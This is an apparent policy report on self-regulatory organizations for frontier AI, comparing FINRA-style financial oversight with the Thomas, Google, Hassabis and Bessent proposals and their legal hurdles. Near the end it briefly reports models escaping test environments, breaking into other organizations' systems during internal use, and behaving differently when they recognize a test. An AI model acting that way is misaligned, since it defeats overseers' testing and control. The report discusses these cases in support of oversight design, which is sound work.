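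Any company that dislikes the rule can list elsewhere, but the proposal may still be useful, because some exchanges try to attract companies and investors with stricter standards. The new Texas Stock Exchange, for example, has asked the SEC to let it require a minimum share price of $8 in an initial public offering, twice the figure at its two big competitors (Alois 2026, *Texas Stock Exchange Asks SEC For Changes In Listing Standards*). If investors came to value independent AI examinations, larger exchanges might copy the rule. Mahoney's optimistic theory of exchanges predicts this, but Pirrong's history of manipulation is a reason for doubt, since much of the harm from an AI accident would fall on people who own no shares in the company.

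The proposal could also face a legal challenge. In December 2024, a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's approval of Nasdaq rules on disclosing the diversity of company boards, because it found the rules too loosely related to the purposes of the Securities Exchange Act. Supporters of an AI safety standard would have a stronger argument, because a serious AI accident could destroy much of a company's value, and investors have an obvious interest in knowing how well the company guards against one. But the further a rule goes toward protecting the general public, the harder it becomes to defend as a protection for investors.

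Annual examinations would also be slow for a frontier developer. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 seven weeks apart, so an annual examiner would often be looking at models the company had already replaced. The proposal has one advantage over the accord and the embedded teams. If the SEC approved it, a listed company could not drop its examiner after a bad report and stay listed on the exchange.

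## Proposals for a self-regulatory organization for frontier AI

Unlike a stock exchange's listing standards, the rules of a self-regulatory organization (SRO) with compulsory membership would bind every frontier developer. A law student's article proposed such an SRO in 2026, and a draft executive order included the idea about four months later.

### Where the idea came from

Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, proposed an AI version of FINRA in April. Besides the competitive pressure on careful companies, he argued that developers know far more about their models than any regulator and that models change faster than legislation can. He also argued that some of the possible harms are irreversible, so a lawsuit would come too late. Under his plan, Congress would create a supervising agency, which would recognize the Frontier Model Forum as the SRO. Every major frontier developer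 except xAI already belonged to this industry association. If a model scored above a set level on the forum's test for biological risk, for example, its developer would have to submit the results of further tests before releasing it. If the developer released the model without them, the forum could suspend the model and fine the company.

In June, the federal government intervened without any such system. An executive order that President Trump signed on June 2 didn't compel companies to share information about their latest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Later that month, the government used export controls, which normally restrict sales abroad, to block foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both and spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return, with no established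 procedure. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same restrictions, at first limited GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. Both companies thought the measures were excessive for the safety problems officials had identified.

Google's white paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), published that month, linked to Thomas's article and proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. On July 14, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, published his own version in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* and told Axios he wanted the new body operating "before year-end". Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a similar regulator that would report to the SEC. White House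 chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan, according to Claims Journal's version of the story, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who are bitter rivals, both praised Hassabis's plan. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a Trump adviser who generally opposes regulating technology, also praised it because he preferred it to direct government regulation. The plan may have appealed to people partly because it left so much undecided. On July 30, Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, filled in many of the missing details and changed some of his own.

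### What each version contains

Two of the plans initially define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold that only a handful of models exceed.

| | Thomas, April | Google, June | Hassabis, July | Bessent plan, July | Thomas, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Developers above a set size, measured by computing power, revenue or research spending | Developers of frontier models (10²⁶ at first) | Developers whose models reach the body's benchmarks | Not specified | Developers of frontier models (10²⁶ at first) |
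| Supervisor | A new agency | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | US government, agency not named | SEC | A new body inside the Commerce Department |
| Board | One seat per company, plus independent directors | Independent directors and industry | Independent majority, with industry, government and open-source seats | Not specified | Independent majority of two or three, with elected industry seats |
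| Funding | Fees from developers | Industry | Mostly industry | Not specified | Levy on companies that supply computing power |
| Testing | Developers submit results of tests the SRO requires | Outside auditors check procedures each year, and later the models | The body tests models with federal agencies, up to 30 days before release | Not specified | SRO staff audit developers, and models must pass safety tests |
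| Power to block a release | Yes | Not spelled out | None at first, then a model must pass | Not specified | Yes, including models only for internal use |

Google's plan is the closest to self-certification. Before releasing a major new model, a developer would attest to the FARO that it had followed its own published framework. Auditors would also check each year whether it had done so, using predefined sets of documents such as model cards. The developer could respond to their findings before they finalized the report, which would go only to the FARO.

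Each of these limits has a reason, such as protecting trade secrets, but together they would make the audits fairly weak. An auditor who reads only what a company has prepared is in much the same position as the examiners who trusted Madoff's records. Google wants auditors to examine the models themselves once the FARO has settled its technical standards. Until then, the audits would be "voluntary", according to Google's announcement of the plan, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026).

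Hassabis would give the new body better evidence by having it test models for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for signs of deception. It would eventually write secret tests, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them. He also suggests the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers if the risks became serious enough. Competitors who agreed to slow down could be breaking antitrust law, so they would probably need the exemption that Thomas wants Congress to write.

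According to Kahn, deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio said he understood the practical case for starting with voluntary reviews but wanted a "clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory ones. Hassabis says compulsory reviews "could quickly follow" once the tests prove reliable, but he doesn't say who would decide that they have. Congress took more than 40 years to make membership of the brokers' SRO compulsory.

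Thomas's July version has the strongest supervisor. He expects an SRO left to itself to write one set of rules that satisfies the law and then stop, so the supervisor could demand a rule on a particular topic by a deadline and write its own if the SRO's response was inadequate. In Van Koten and Ortmann's model of self-regulation, the threat of government action doubled the SRO's effort, which supports this idea.

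### Capture by a few large members

FINRA has more than 3,200 member firms, but an AI SRO might have a dozen, each with far more political influence than a typical broker. Thomas replies that a dozen companies are easier to watch than thousands. He also expects members to want their rivals scrutinized, because any given rule will burden some developers more than others. The Nasdaq dealers are a reason to doubt this, since they competed for the same customers yet punished colleagues who offered better prices. AI developers would also share an interest in tests that they can all pass, and some own stakes in their competitors, as Google does in Anthropic.

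Thomas proposes protecting the board from capture by requiring each new independent governor to win majority support from both the industry governors and the independent ones. This should produce governors the industry respects, but it would also let the industry veto anyone it expected to be difficult. Critics of FINRA's plan for its own board similarly worry about who would choose the public's representatives.

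His funding plan is better. Companies that supply computing power would pay a levy, within upper and lower limits set by Congress, and pass the cost on to all their customers. Google and Microsoft would pay a large share, so the money would still come partly from the industry. But a developer that disliked a test result couldn't threaten to take its fees elsewhere, as a bond issuer can with a rating agency.

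The Council on Foreign Relations would go further and separate writing standards from testing. Developers could fund shared testing equipment, but the standards would be funded only from outside the industry. This would stop companies from paying the people who define "safe", though it would require finding other funders.

The SRO's penalties also matter. According to Kahn, Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said its fines are so low that some large brokers would rather pay one occasionally than pay to comply. An AI developer would probably worry more about a delayed release than a fine.

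Some critics object to the proposals' scope. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that Google is helping to define which AI problems deserve attention. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that the public won't trust a body that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. Adding these subjects would slow down a body that tests for bioweapons, but the objection supports Steele's view that an SRO should have only a narrow role alongside public regulators.

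### New companies and open models

An SRO's members could write rules that keep competitors out. Thomas thinks this is a smaller problem in AI than in brokerage, because a company that spends billions of dollars on training can afford to comply. That may not hold if training gets cheaper. In July, the Chinese startup Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivals more expensive models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

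All the detailed plans exempt models below the frontier, so it matters who sets the threshold. Hassabis would let the new body choose the benchmarks. Thomas would leave the threshold to the supervisor, because existing members would have an incentive to set it to their own advantage. *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece in favor of an SRO, also argues that members shouldn't control it. Leaving the threshold to the supervisor is safer, since the threshold determines both who must follow the rules and who can vote on them.

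Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to regulate because their developers may be abroad and have no reason to cooperate. Thomas would make companies that offer such a model in the US responsible for having it tested. The supervisor could test some models at public expense and keep a registry of those it had cleared. A company using one would have to attest that it hadn't weakened the safeguards. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but would have no vote, partly because their staff couldn't get the security clearances needed for sensitive tests.

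Thomas concedes that a determined individual could still get hold of a foreign model, but argues that businesses account for most use and much of the risk. That is plausible for everyday harms but less reassuring about biological weapons, because a group planning an attack wouldn't need a law-abiding cloud provider. Hassabis told Axios that open models could have dangerous biological and nuclear capabilities within 18 months. No US regulator, whether an SRO or a government agency, could do much about a foreign open model after its release.

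### The choice of supervisor

The SEC has more experience overseeing SROs than any other agency, but Thomas points out that it lacks the technical knowledge and security clearances to judge tests for cyber or biological threats. The CFTC supervises the NFA, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees a similar body for the electricity grid, contrary to Kahn's claim that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to supervise SROs. The SEC's powers concern securities, so Congress would probably need to give it new ones before an AI body could make binding rules under its supervision.

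Thomas would instead build the supervisor around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. CAISI has the relevant expertise but little political influence. Its director resigned in July after about three months, and the administration had already replaced its first choice for director because he had once worked for Anthropic. An SRO's members would have little reason to fear such a supervisor.

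The new body's supervisor will also have to protect its secrets. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that an organization with early access to every developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

### Whether a government agency could do the job

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration instead of an SRO, one that could block a model from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require testing before release, under an Energy Department program (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).

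Thomas accepts that Congress could give an agency all the advantages of an SRO, including industry funding, faster rulemaking and higher pay. He doubts that it would, because it has never given an agency this combination and wouldn't let civil servants earn the roughly $1 million a year that good AI engineers cost. At that rate, 100 engineers would use up a budget of $100 million.

This is a good practical argument against an ordinary agency, but Congress could instead create a body like the PCAOB, the auditors' regulator, which Google lists among its models for the FARO. The new body could pay experts market salaries without giving developers any board seats if its supervisor appointed the board, as the SEC does at the PCAOB.

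The drawback of a board like the PCAOB's is political control, as the SEC showed when it removed most of the board's members. Thomas wants an SRO partly to avoid this, because he writes that the president can dismiss the leaders of independent agencies at will after the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Under his proposal, only the SRO's board could remove a board member, and members would serve staggered terms of more than four years. Congress would therefore have to choose between a board that developers help to elect and one that a president can replace.

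### The constitutional problem

The private nondelegation doctrine bars private bodies from using government power without real government control. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers set working hours for the rest. Four years later it upheld a revised system in which producers could propose prices but a government commission made the final decision.

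FINRA's defenders rely on the same distinction, because the SEC approves its rules and hears appeals. But an appeal can come too late. FINRA tried to expel a Utah broker, Alpine Securities, through an expedited process. Because a broker generally can't operate outside FINRA, the expulsion could have closed the company before the SEC considered the merits. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, concluded that it was probably unconstitutional for a private body to expel a company this way before the SEC had reviewed the case.

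The ruling was preliminary and left most of FINRA's powers intact. FINRA then changed its rules, and in April 2026 a federal district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge, according to the Washington Examiner. Appeals courts have disagreed about a private regulator that Congress created for horse racing in 2020. One court objected that the supervising agency couldn't rewrite the regulator's rules. After Congress fixed that, the same court objected that the regulator had too much power to enforce them. Two other courts upheld the law. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told all three to reconsider.

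An AI SRO that could block releases might face the same difficulty as FINRA. If a model can't go on sale until it passes a test, failing keeps it off the market before any official has reviewed the result. A court might allow this because blocking one model is less drastic than closing a company. But Thomas would require a developer to appeal to the SRO's board before appealing to the supervisor, which could easily take longer than the seven weeks between Anthropic's last two major releases.

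The doctrine could also slow rulemaking. In April, Thomas wanted minor changes, such as new testing benchmarks, to take effect immediately unless the agency suspended them. In July, he wrote that the supervisor must approve every new rule. The later version is legally safer, but a body that updates its tests every quarter, as Hassabis suggests, would need a supervisor that approves changes quickly.

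### What the legal critics conclude

Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, agrees that the government lacks the expertise and speed to evaluate frontier models. He considers this a serious but incomplete argument for delegating to private experts. In an abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), he warns that self-regulation has failed in recurring ways and faces constitutional barriers that its supporters may not fully acknowledge.

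The Cato Institute essay proposes that several private bodies write standards and test models, each overseen by an agency that already knows the subject. One for cybersecurity might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biology to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would define which models count as frontier and set minimum standards. Orders that block a model or punish a company would come from an agency or take effect only after a prompt, independent agency review. Congress could set deadlines for these reviews and decide whether a developer could release the model with temporary safeguards during an appeal.

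Keeping coercive decisions in government would answer much of the nondelegation objection. The case for several competing evaluators is weaker. Bond issuers learned to shop among rating agencies, and the essay acknowledges that developers might look for the most lenient evaluator. A general-purpose model would also need approval from several bodies at once.

The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, its lawyer Morgan (2026) relies on the Appointments Clause, which governs how federal officers are appointed and requires Senate confirmation for the most senior. He argues that FINRA examines firms and enforces federal law, but nobody there holds office under that clause. The foundation has made the same argument in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

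Morgan objects to who holds the power rather than to how closely the SEC watches them, so more supervision would not fix this problem. The dispute is over whether FINRA is really part of the government, and that is easier to argue about an SRO when its supervisor has more control over it. If courts agreed with Morgan, Thomas's board would be especially vulnerable, since he designed it to be outside the president's control. The Cato proposal would be less vulnerable because its private bodies would have less power. So far FINRA has survived with limited changes, which suggests that Congress could create an AI SRO if an agency reviewed its most serious decisions before they took effect.

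### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

No AI SRO exists, and Hassabis's goal of having one by the end of the year looks unlikely to be met. Over the summer, the administration circulated a draft executive order to create one, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported in late August that the order had lost momentum. In September, Bessent said the government would not be a "liability shield" for AI companies (Pringle 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). A week later, the White House and six companies signed the accord under which the companies hire their own auditors.

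Congress has considered many other plans. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills by mid-September. The main ones that concern frontier models are:

- **The Great American AI Act**, a bipartisan draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Auditors with a license from CAISI would check developers, which could face penalties of $1 million per violation (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). CAISI would get $100 million a year, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.
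- **The FRONTIER Act**, H.R. 9925, which Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, described in July as a possible first comprehensive federal framework for frontier AI.
- **The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act**, Hawley and Blumenthal's bill for compulsory testing by the Energy Department.

In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, added principles that favor a federal role in testing (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)). None of these plans had become law by early December. Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will expire.

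Thomas argues that a self-regulatory organization could start without Congress. The president could use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets companies cooperate on national defense, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and protect them from antitrust claims. The group would write testing guidelines for CAISI to approve, and the government could refuse to buy AI from companies that didn't follow them. Developers that sell little to the government could still ignore the guidelines, and making membership compulsory would take an act of Congress.

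## How far the financial evidence carries over to frontier AI

Whether Congress should copy FINRA depends partly on how closely frontier AI resembles finance. The six conditions drawn from the financial cases are one way to check. The table below uses them to rate a safety framework that a developer applies to itself, the same framework with an auditor the developer hires, and a compulsory SRO similar to Thomas's July design. The ratings are again judgments, and they cover only catastrophic risks.

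| Condition | Framework alone | With a hired auditor | With a compulsory SRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible failure | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Own loss | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Clear standard | No | No | Partly |
| Outside evidence | No | Partly | Yes |
| Power to stop | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Independent checker | No | No | Partly |

On these ratings, hiring an auditor improves one condition and an SRO improves four. Neither makes it easier to learn from a catastrophe or makes the developer bear much more of the harm.

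### Visible failure: 30 releases without a catastrophe

Some AI failures come to light quickly, as when models got out of their test environments in 2026. Catastrophes should be much rarer. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage.

Suppose developers release 30 frontier models and none causes a catastrophe. If every release carries the same risk, *p*, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of this clean record is (1 − *p*)³⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 9.5%, so at 95% confidence the record rules out only a risk above roughly 10% per release.

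| True risk per release | Chance of 30 releases without a catastrophe | Clean releases needed to rule out this risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 29 |
| 5% | 21% | 59 |
| 1% | 74% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 97% | 2,995 |

A developer that released a model every seven weeks would need about 40 years to rule out a 1% risk.

The assumptions also overstate how much a clean record shows. New models are usually more capable than old ones, so a clean record is weak evidence that the next release will be safe. If developers use similar safeguards, one undiscovered flaw could affect many models at once, and 30 releases would provide less evidence than 30 independent trials.

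Back-testing avoids this problem in banking because it checks a bank's estimates against ordinary bad days. A regulator could do something similar with smaller AI failures. For example, developers would predict how often users will get past a model's safeguards, and the regulator would compare those predictions with later counts. This would test how well developers understand their models, though it might not predict a catastrophe.

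According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed some of SB 53's categories of critical safety incidents to those that result in harm. This reduces paperwork, but it leaves out some of the near misses that would be most useful for back-testing. An auditor or SRO could collect data on them, but a clean record would still provide little evidence about the risk of rare disasters.

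### Own loss: fines and the cost of a delay

A developer can expect to profit from a false safety statement when the gain exceeds the chance of being caught times the loss if caught. The gain might come from avoiding a week's delay to a release. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). That is about $1.4 million a day, so even the smallest of these companies takes in more in a day than the maximum fine for a first violation.

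Customers keep paying for older models during a delay, so a developer loses only part of its revenue. The table assumes that this loss is 5% of revenue and that regulators catch one false statement in three, the rate Dyck and colleagues estimated for corporate fraud. Both companies are hypothetical.

| | Annual revenue of $500 million | Annual revenue of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in one week | $9.6 million | $962 million |
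| Cost of a one-week delay | $0.48 million | $48 million |
| Expected fine (a third of $1 million) | $0.33 million | $0.33 million |
| Loss on detection needed to deter | $1.4 million | $144 million |

The 5% is a guess, but its exact value hardly matters for the larger company, because the expected fine equals about three and a half minutes of revenue.

California considered bigger penalties. The Assembly analysis shows that an earlier draft of SB 53 had a maximum of $10 million. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes a previous bill with fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost, or 30% for repeat violations. If computing cost $1.5 billion, a 10% fine would be $150 million, just enough to deter the larger company.

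Developers may still tell the truth, because they also have reputations to lose. The larger company would be deterred if it expected exposure to drive away customers worth 0.3% of its annual revenue. But a biased safety judgment may leave no clear evidence, unlike false accounts, which leave invoices and bank records. If outsiders caught only one in 100 biased judgments, the loss needed to deter the company would be $4.8 billion, almost 10% of its annual revenue.

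Suspending a model has an advantage over a fixed fine because it costs a larger developer more. If a week's suspension costs about as much as a week's delay, deterring a developer with a one-in-three chance of getting caught would take more than three weeks of suspension for each week of delay it could avoid, whatever its size. Suspending a model that customers already use would probably cost more than delaying its release, which strengthens the deterrent but also makes regulators more reluctant to use it.

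None of these penalties would make a developer pay for a catastrophe. Thomas argues that AI companies will discount the risk of huge lawsuits because they couldn't pay the damages. A company worth $500 billion that caused $5 trillion in damage could lose at most a tenth of that. Insurance would not cover the rest, judging by nuclear power. Thomas reports that the entire pool of private insurers offers nuclear policies of only $500 million, which is less than the cover on a single commercial aircraft.

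### Standards, evidence and control

A developer's framework is a weak standard because the developer can rewrite it and it often sets no fixed passing score. The science of testing models is also immature. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that models outgrow benchmarks, that test results often come without a stated margin of error, and that a model can change after someone certifies it. Hiring an auditor doesn't solve these problems. A self-regulatory organization (SRO) could at least hold every developer to the same standard, even if that standard was imperfect.

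Illinois's audit law suggests what auditors hired by AI developers might do. In July 2026, the state became the first to require independent audits of frontier developers. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audit requirement starts a year later, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The developer hires the auditor, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, according to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that the auditor checks whether the company follows its own standards, and that New York dropped a similar requirement after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

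Illinois's audit system is in one way weaker than Gujarat's old one, in which factories chose and paid their auditors but the state set the pollution limits. In Illinois, the AI developer chooses both the auditor and most of what the auditor measures. The audits should still catch a company that skips a test it promised to run, which is an improvement.

Outside evidence depends on access, which developers grant at their own discretion, one release at a time, and under confidentiality agreements, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Even METR's team stays only as long as Anthropic allows. An SRO with a legal right to enter would not need the developer's permission. Employees are another source of evidence, and SB 53 protects some of them. According to Morrison Foerster (2025), developers must give staff who handle serious risks a yearly reminder of their rights, and a whistleblower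 is entitled to monthly updates on the company's investigation.

The export controls of June 2026 took models off the market without a set procedure for judging their safety, and the White House accord did not create one. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Tom Wheeler (2026) objects that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope of their own oversight. A self-regulatory organization (SRO) could have clear powers to stop a release, but its independence would be harder to secure because about a dozen members would elect part of its board.

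### Where AI is harder to regulate than finance

Futures exchanges can learn from mistakes because most failed contracts go untraded. If an AI developer wrongly judged that its model could not help someone build a biological weapon, the harm could be irreversible, and most of the victims would have had no dealings with the developer. They could not have protected themselves by choosing a safer product, as a careful investor can by choosing a different broker.

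AI models can also pose risks before they go on sale. A futures contract has no effect until trading opens, but developers use new models internally, and some of these models have already broken into other organizations' systems during that use. A procedure that begins at release would miss the risks from internal use.

Another difference is that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. KPMG's partners also prepared specially for inspections they knew were coming, but they chose to cheat. An AI model could do well on a test and badly in ordinary use without anyone at the developer intending or knowing it. Inspecting the company's conduct would not reveal this, so testers would have to disguise some tests as normal work and compare the results with records of real use.

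### Where AI is easier to regulate

An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to watch, as Thomas points out, and far fewer products. If a dozen developers each released a model every seven weeks, the regulator would receive about 89 filings a year. The CFTC's product numbers suggest that it recently received about 4,000 new products a year.

Each public release also gives outsiders an obvious time to check a model, and they can start testing it the same day. Developers sell to large businesses that care about security, so they could lose valuable customers over a serious deception. Banks' loan estimates get much less public attention.

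AI tests are also easier to repeat than bank examinations. An evaluator can give the same model the same task thousands of times, with and without its safeguards, while a bank examiner can't rerun last year's loans with different borrowers. For many questions, repeating a measurement of an AI model is even cheaper than it was in Gujarat, as long as the evaluator has access to the exact version the developer tested.

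These advantages help more with checking specific claims, such as how often a safeguard works, than with judging the overall chance of a catastrophe. The financial evidence is therefore more useful for checking a developer's claims than for deciding how much risk is acceptable.

### Steele's case for a narrow role

*The Art of Evading Regulation* (Roosevelt Institute, 2026) quotes Steele's conclusion from financial crises that self-regulation can be only "a small part of a broader regulatory framework". The banking studies give him some support. Banks' trading models looked accurate in calm years, but banks under-reported risk most after Lehman Brothers collapsed. An AI self-regulator could also do well in ordinary years and fail when its members had the most to lose.

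Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, instead want Congress to start again with a new, expert public agency. They compare current AI policy to software that programmers keep patching rather than rebuilding. Governments build up this "debt" when they apply laws written for other industries to new technology. Copying FINRA too closely could add to the debt, though Congress could write a new law that adapts FINRA's structure to AI.

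The best reply to Steele is that the strong public regulator he has in mind may not be available. The law article *Governing AI Without Agencies* argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made agencies' rules easier to challenge and their interpretations of the law less influential. AI policy also changes from one president to the next. The article predicts that self-regulatory organizations will become one of the main ways the US governs AI in the near term. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standards and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls.

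This is a good argument for having a private body write tests and employ the experts, but a weaker one for relying on that body to punish its members. An SRO works better when its members fear the agency that supervises it, and an agency too weak to regulate AI directly may also be too weak to supervise an SRO.

Thomas partly addresses this by letting the supervisor act against developers without waiting for the SRO. He also limits the SRO to catastrophic risks, so he and Steele disagree less than their titles suggest. The financial record supports Steele's view on who should have the final say and Thomas's on who should do most of the technical work. The Cato Institute essay proposes a similar division, with regulation that is "unmistakably governmental where coercion begins".

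### Five rules and the cases behind them

The financial cases suggest five rules for such a system:

| Rule | Financial case |
|---|---|
| Developers certify routine updates themselves | Exchanges have certified thousands of ordinary futures without a known major failure |
| Models at a new capability level need prior review | Bitcoin futures needed only the same one-day notice as a smaller version of a familiar stock index future |
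| Reviewers gather their own evidence | Peregrine and Madoff deceived examiners who relied on the firm's documents |
| A government agency can suspend a release | Nobody had stopped sports contracts by the time they became an established business |
| Developers don't choose or pay their auditors | S&P's ratings rose after issuers began paying, while Gujarat's auditors became more honest when factories stopped choosing them |

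The rules work best together. Prior review of an AI model could fail, as it did for German banks' loan models, if officials can't test the developer's claims.

A developer also shouldn't be able to avoid review by calling a major change routine. The law could require review whenever a new model scores much higher on certain tests, or when the developer can't rule out that the model has crossed a capability threshold. If a developer changes a test or the wording of a threshold, it could report results under both versions for a while. Reporting both would have exposed the sudden fall in JPMorgan's reported risk and made Anthropic's revision of CB-2 easier to judge. The agency could also retest a random sample of routine certifications to keep developers honest.

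Prior review shouldn't excuse the developer either. Pringle reports that Bessent told AI companies, "We cannot absolve you of responsibility." Congress could state in the law that approval is no defense if the developer withheld evidence.

California may adopt compulsory safety standards and oversight before Congress does. In November, the Governor of California announced next steps on both in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, warns that rules written too early may entrench bad policies, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 addresses this dilemma by making companies disclose evidence that lawmakers can use to write later rules, but the report concludes that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Independent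 evidence and auditor assignment would help even before lawmakers decide which models are too dangerous to release.

### A hypothetical release

Suppose a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue wants to release a new model under these rules. The 30-day review comes from Hassabis's plan, and the limited release resembles the provisional certification suggested in the Cato essay. The test results are invented.

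| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer submits the model, its test results and a certification signed by its safety officer. It asks the agency to treat the model as a routine update. |
| 2 | The agency refuses, because the model saves biology teams 80% more time than the last one did. It randomly assigns an auditor from an approved pool and pays the auditor from an industry levy. |
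| 3–20 | The auditor tests the model with and without safeguards. The developer reported that the safeguards blocked 98% of 500 dangerous requests. The auditor tries 500 new ones, and the safeguards block 91%. |
| 21 | The auditor reports to the agency and the developer at the same time. The developer can respond but can't edit the report. |
| 30 | The agency allows a release to vetted customers and gives the developer 14 days to improve the safeguards. |
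| 44 | The auditor repeats the test with new requests. The safeguards block 98%, and the agency allows a full release. |

The developer's safeguards let 10 dangerous requests through in its own test and 45 in the auditor's. The auditor's requests may have been harder, so the auditor would also rerun some of the developer's requests. If those results matched the developer's report, the developer reported its results truthfully but used an easy test. If they didn't match, the agency would have grounds to investigate a false certification. Thomas suggests that safety officers who sign these documents could need a license from the SRO, which they would personally risk losing.

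The review itself would be fairly cheap. Twelve engineers working for six weeks, each paid $1 million a year, would cost about $1.4 million, plus computing and any experiments with people. If a fifth of the 89 yearly filings needed a full review, the work would take about 25 full-time engineers.

The delay would cost far more. At the earlier rate of $48 million a week, the developer would lose about $254 million if the limited release recovered half the lost revenue. It could reduce this to about $110 million by submitting the model three weeks before its planned release, so that the review overlapped with its own final testing.

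A delay that cost the developer $254 million would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a $100 billion disaster by more than about a quarter of a percentage point. Society's loss would differ somewhat from the developer's, though. Some customers would switch to a competitor, which would gain part of what the developer lost, but hospitals, researchers and security teams would have to wait for a better tool. And with so few catastrophes to learn from, nobody could measure directly whether the review had reduced the risk by that much.

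The whole process takes 44 days, almost as long as the seven weeks between Anthropic's last two major releases. Applying it to every update would leave developers almost permanently under review. It would also encourage them to combine many small changes into a few large releases, which would be harder to test.

The law would also have to settle what happens if the agency misses its deadline. An exchange can start trading a futures contract if the CFTC does nothing. For a model at a new capability level, the safer default is to hold the release, but an agency could then block a model indefinitely without giving a reason. A developer in that position should be able to ask a court to order a decision within days.
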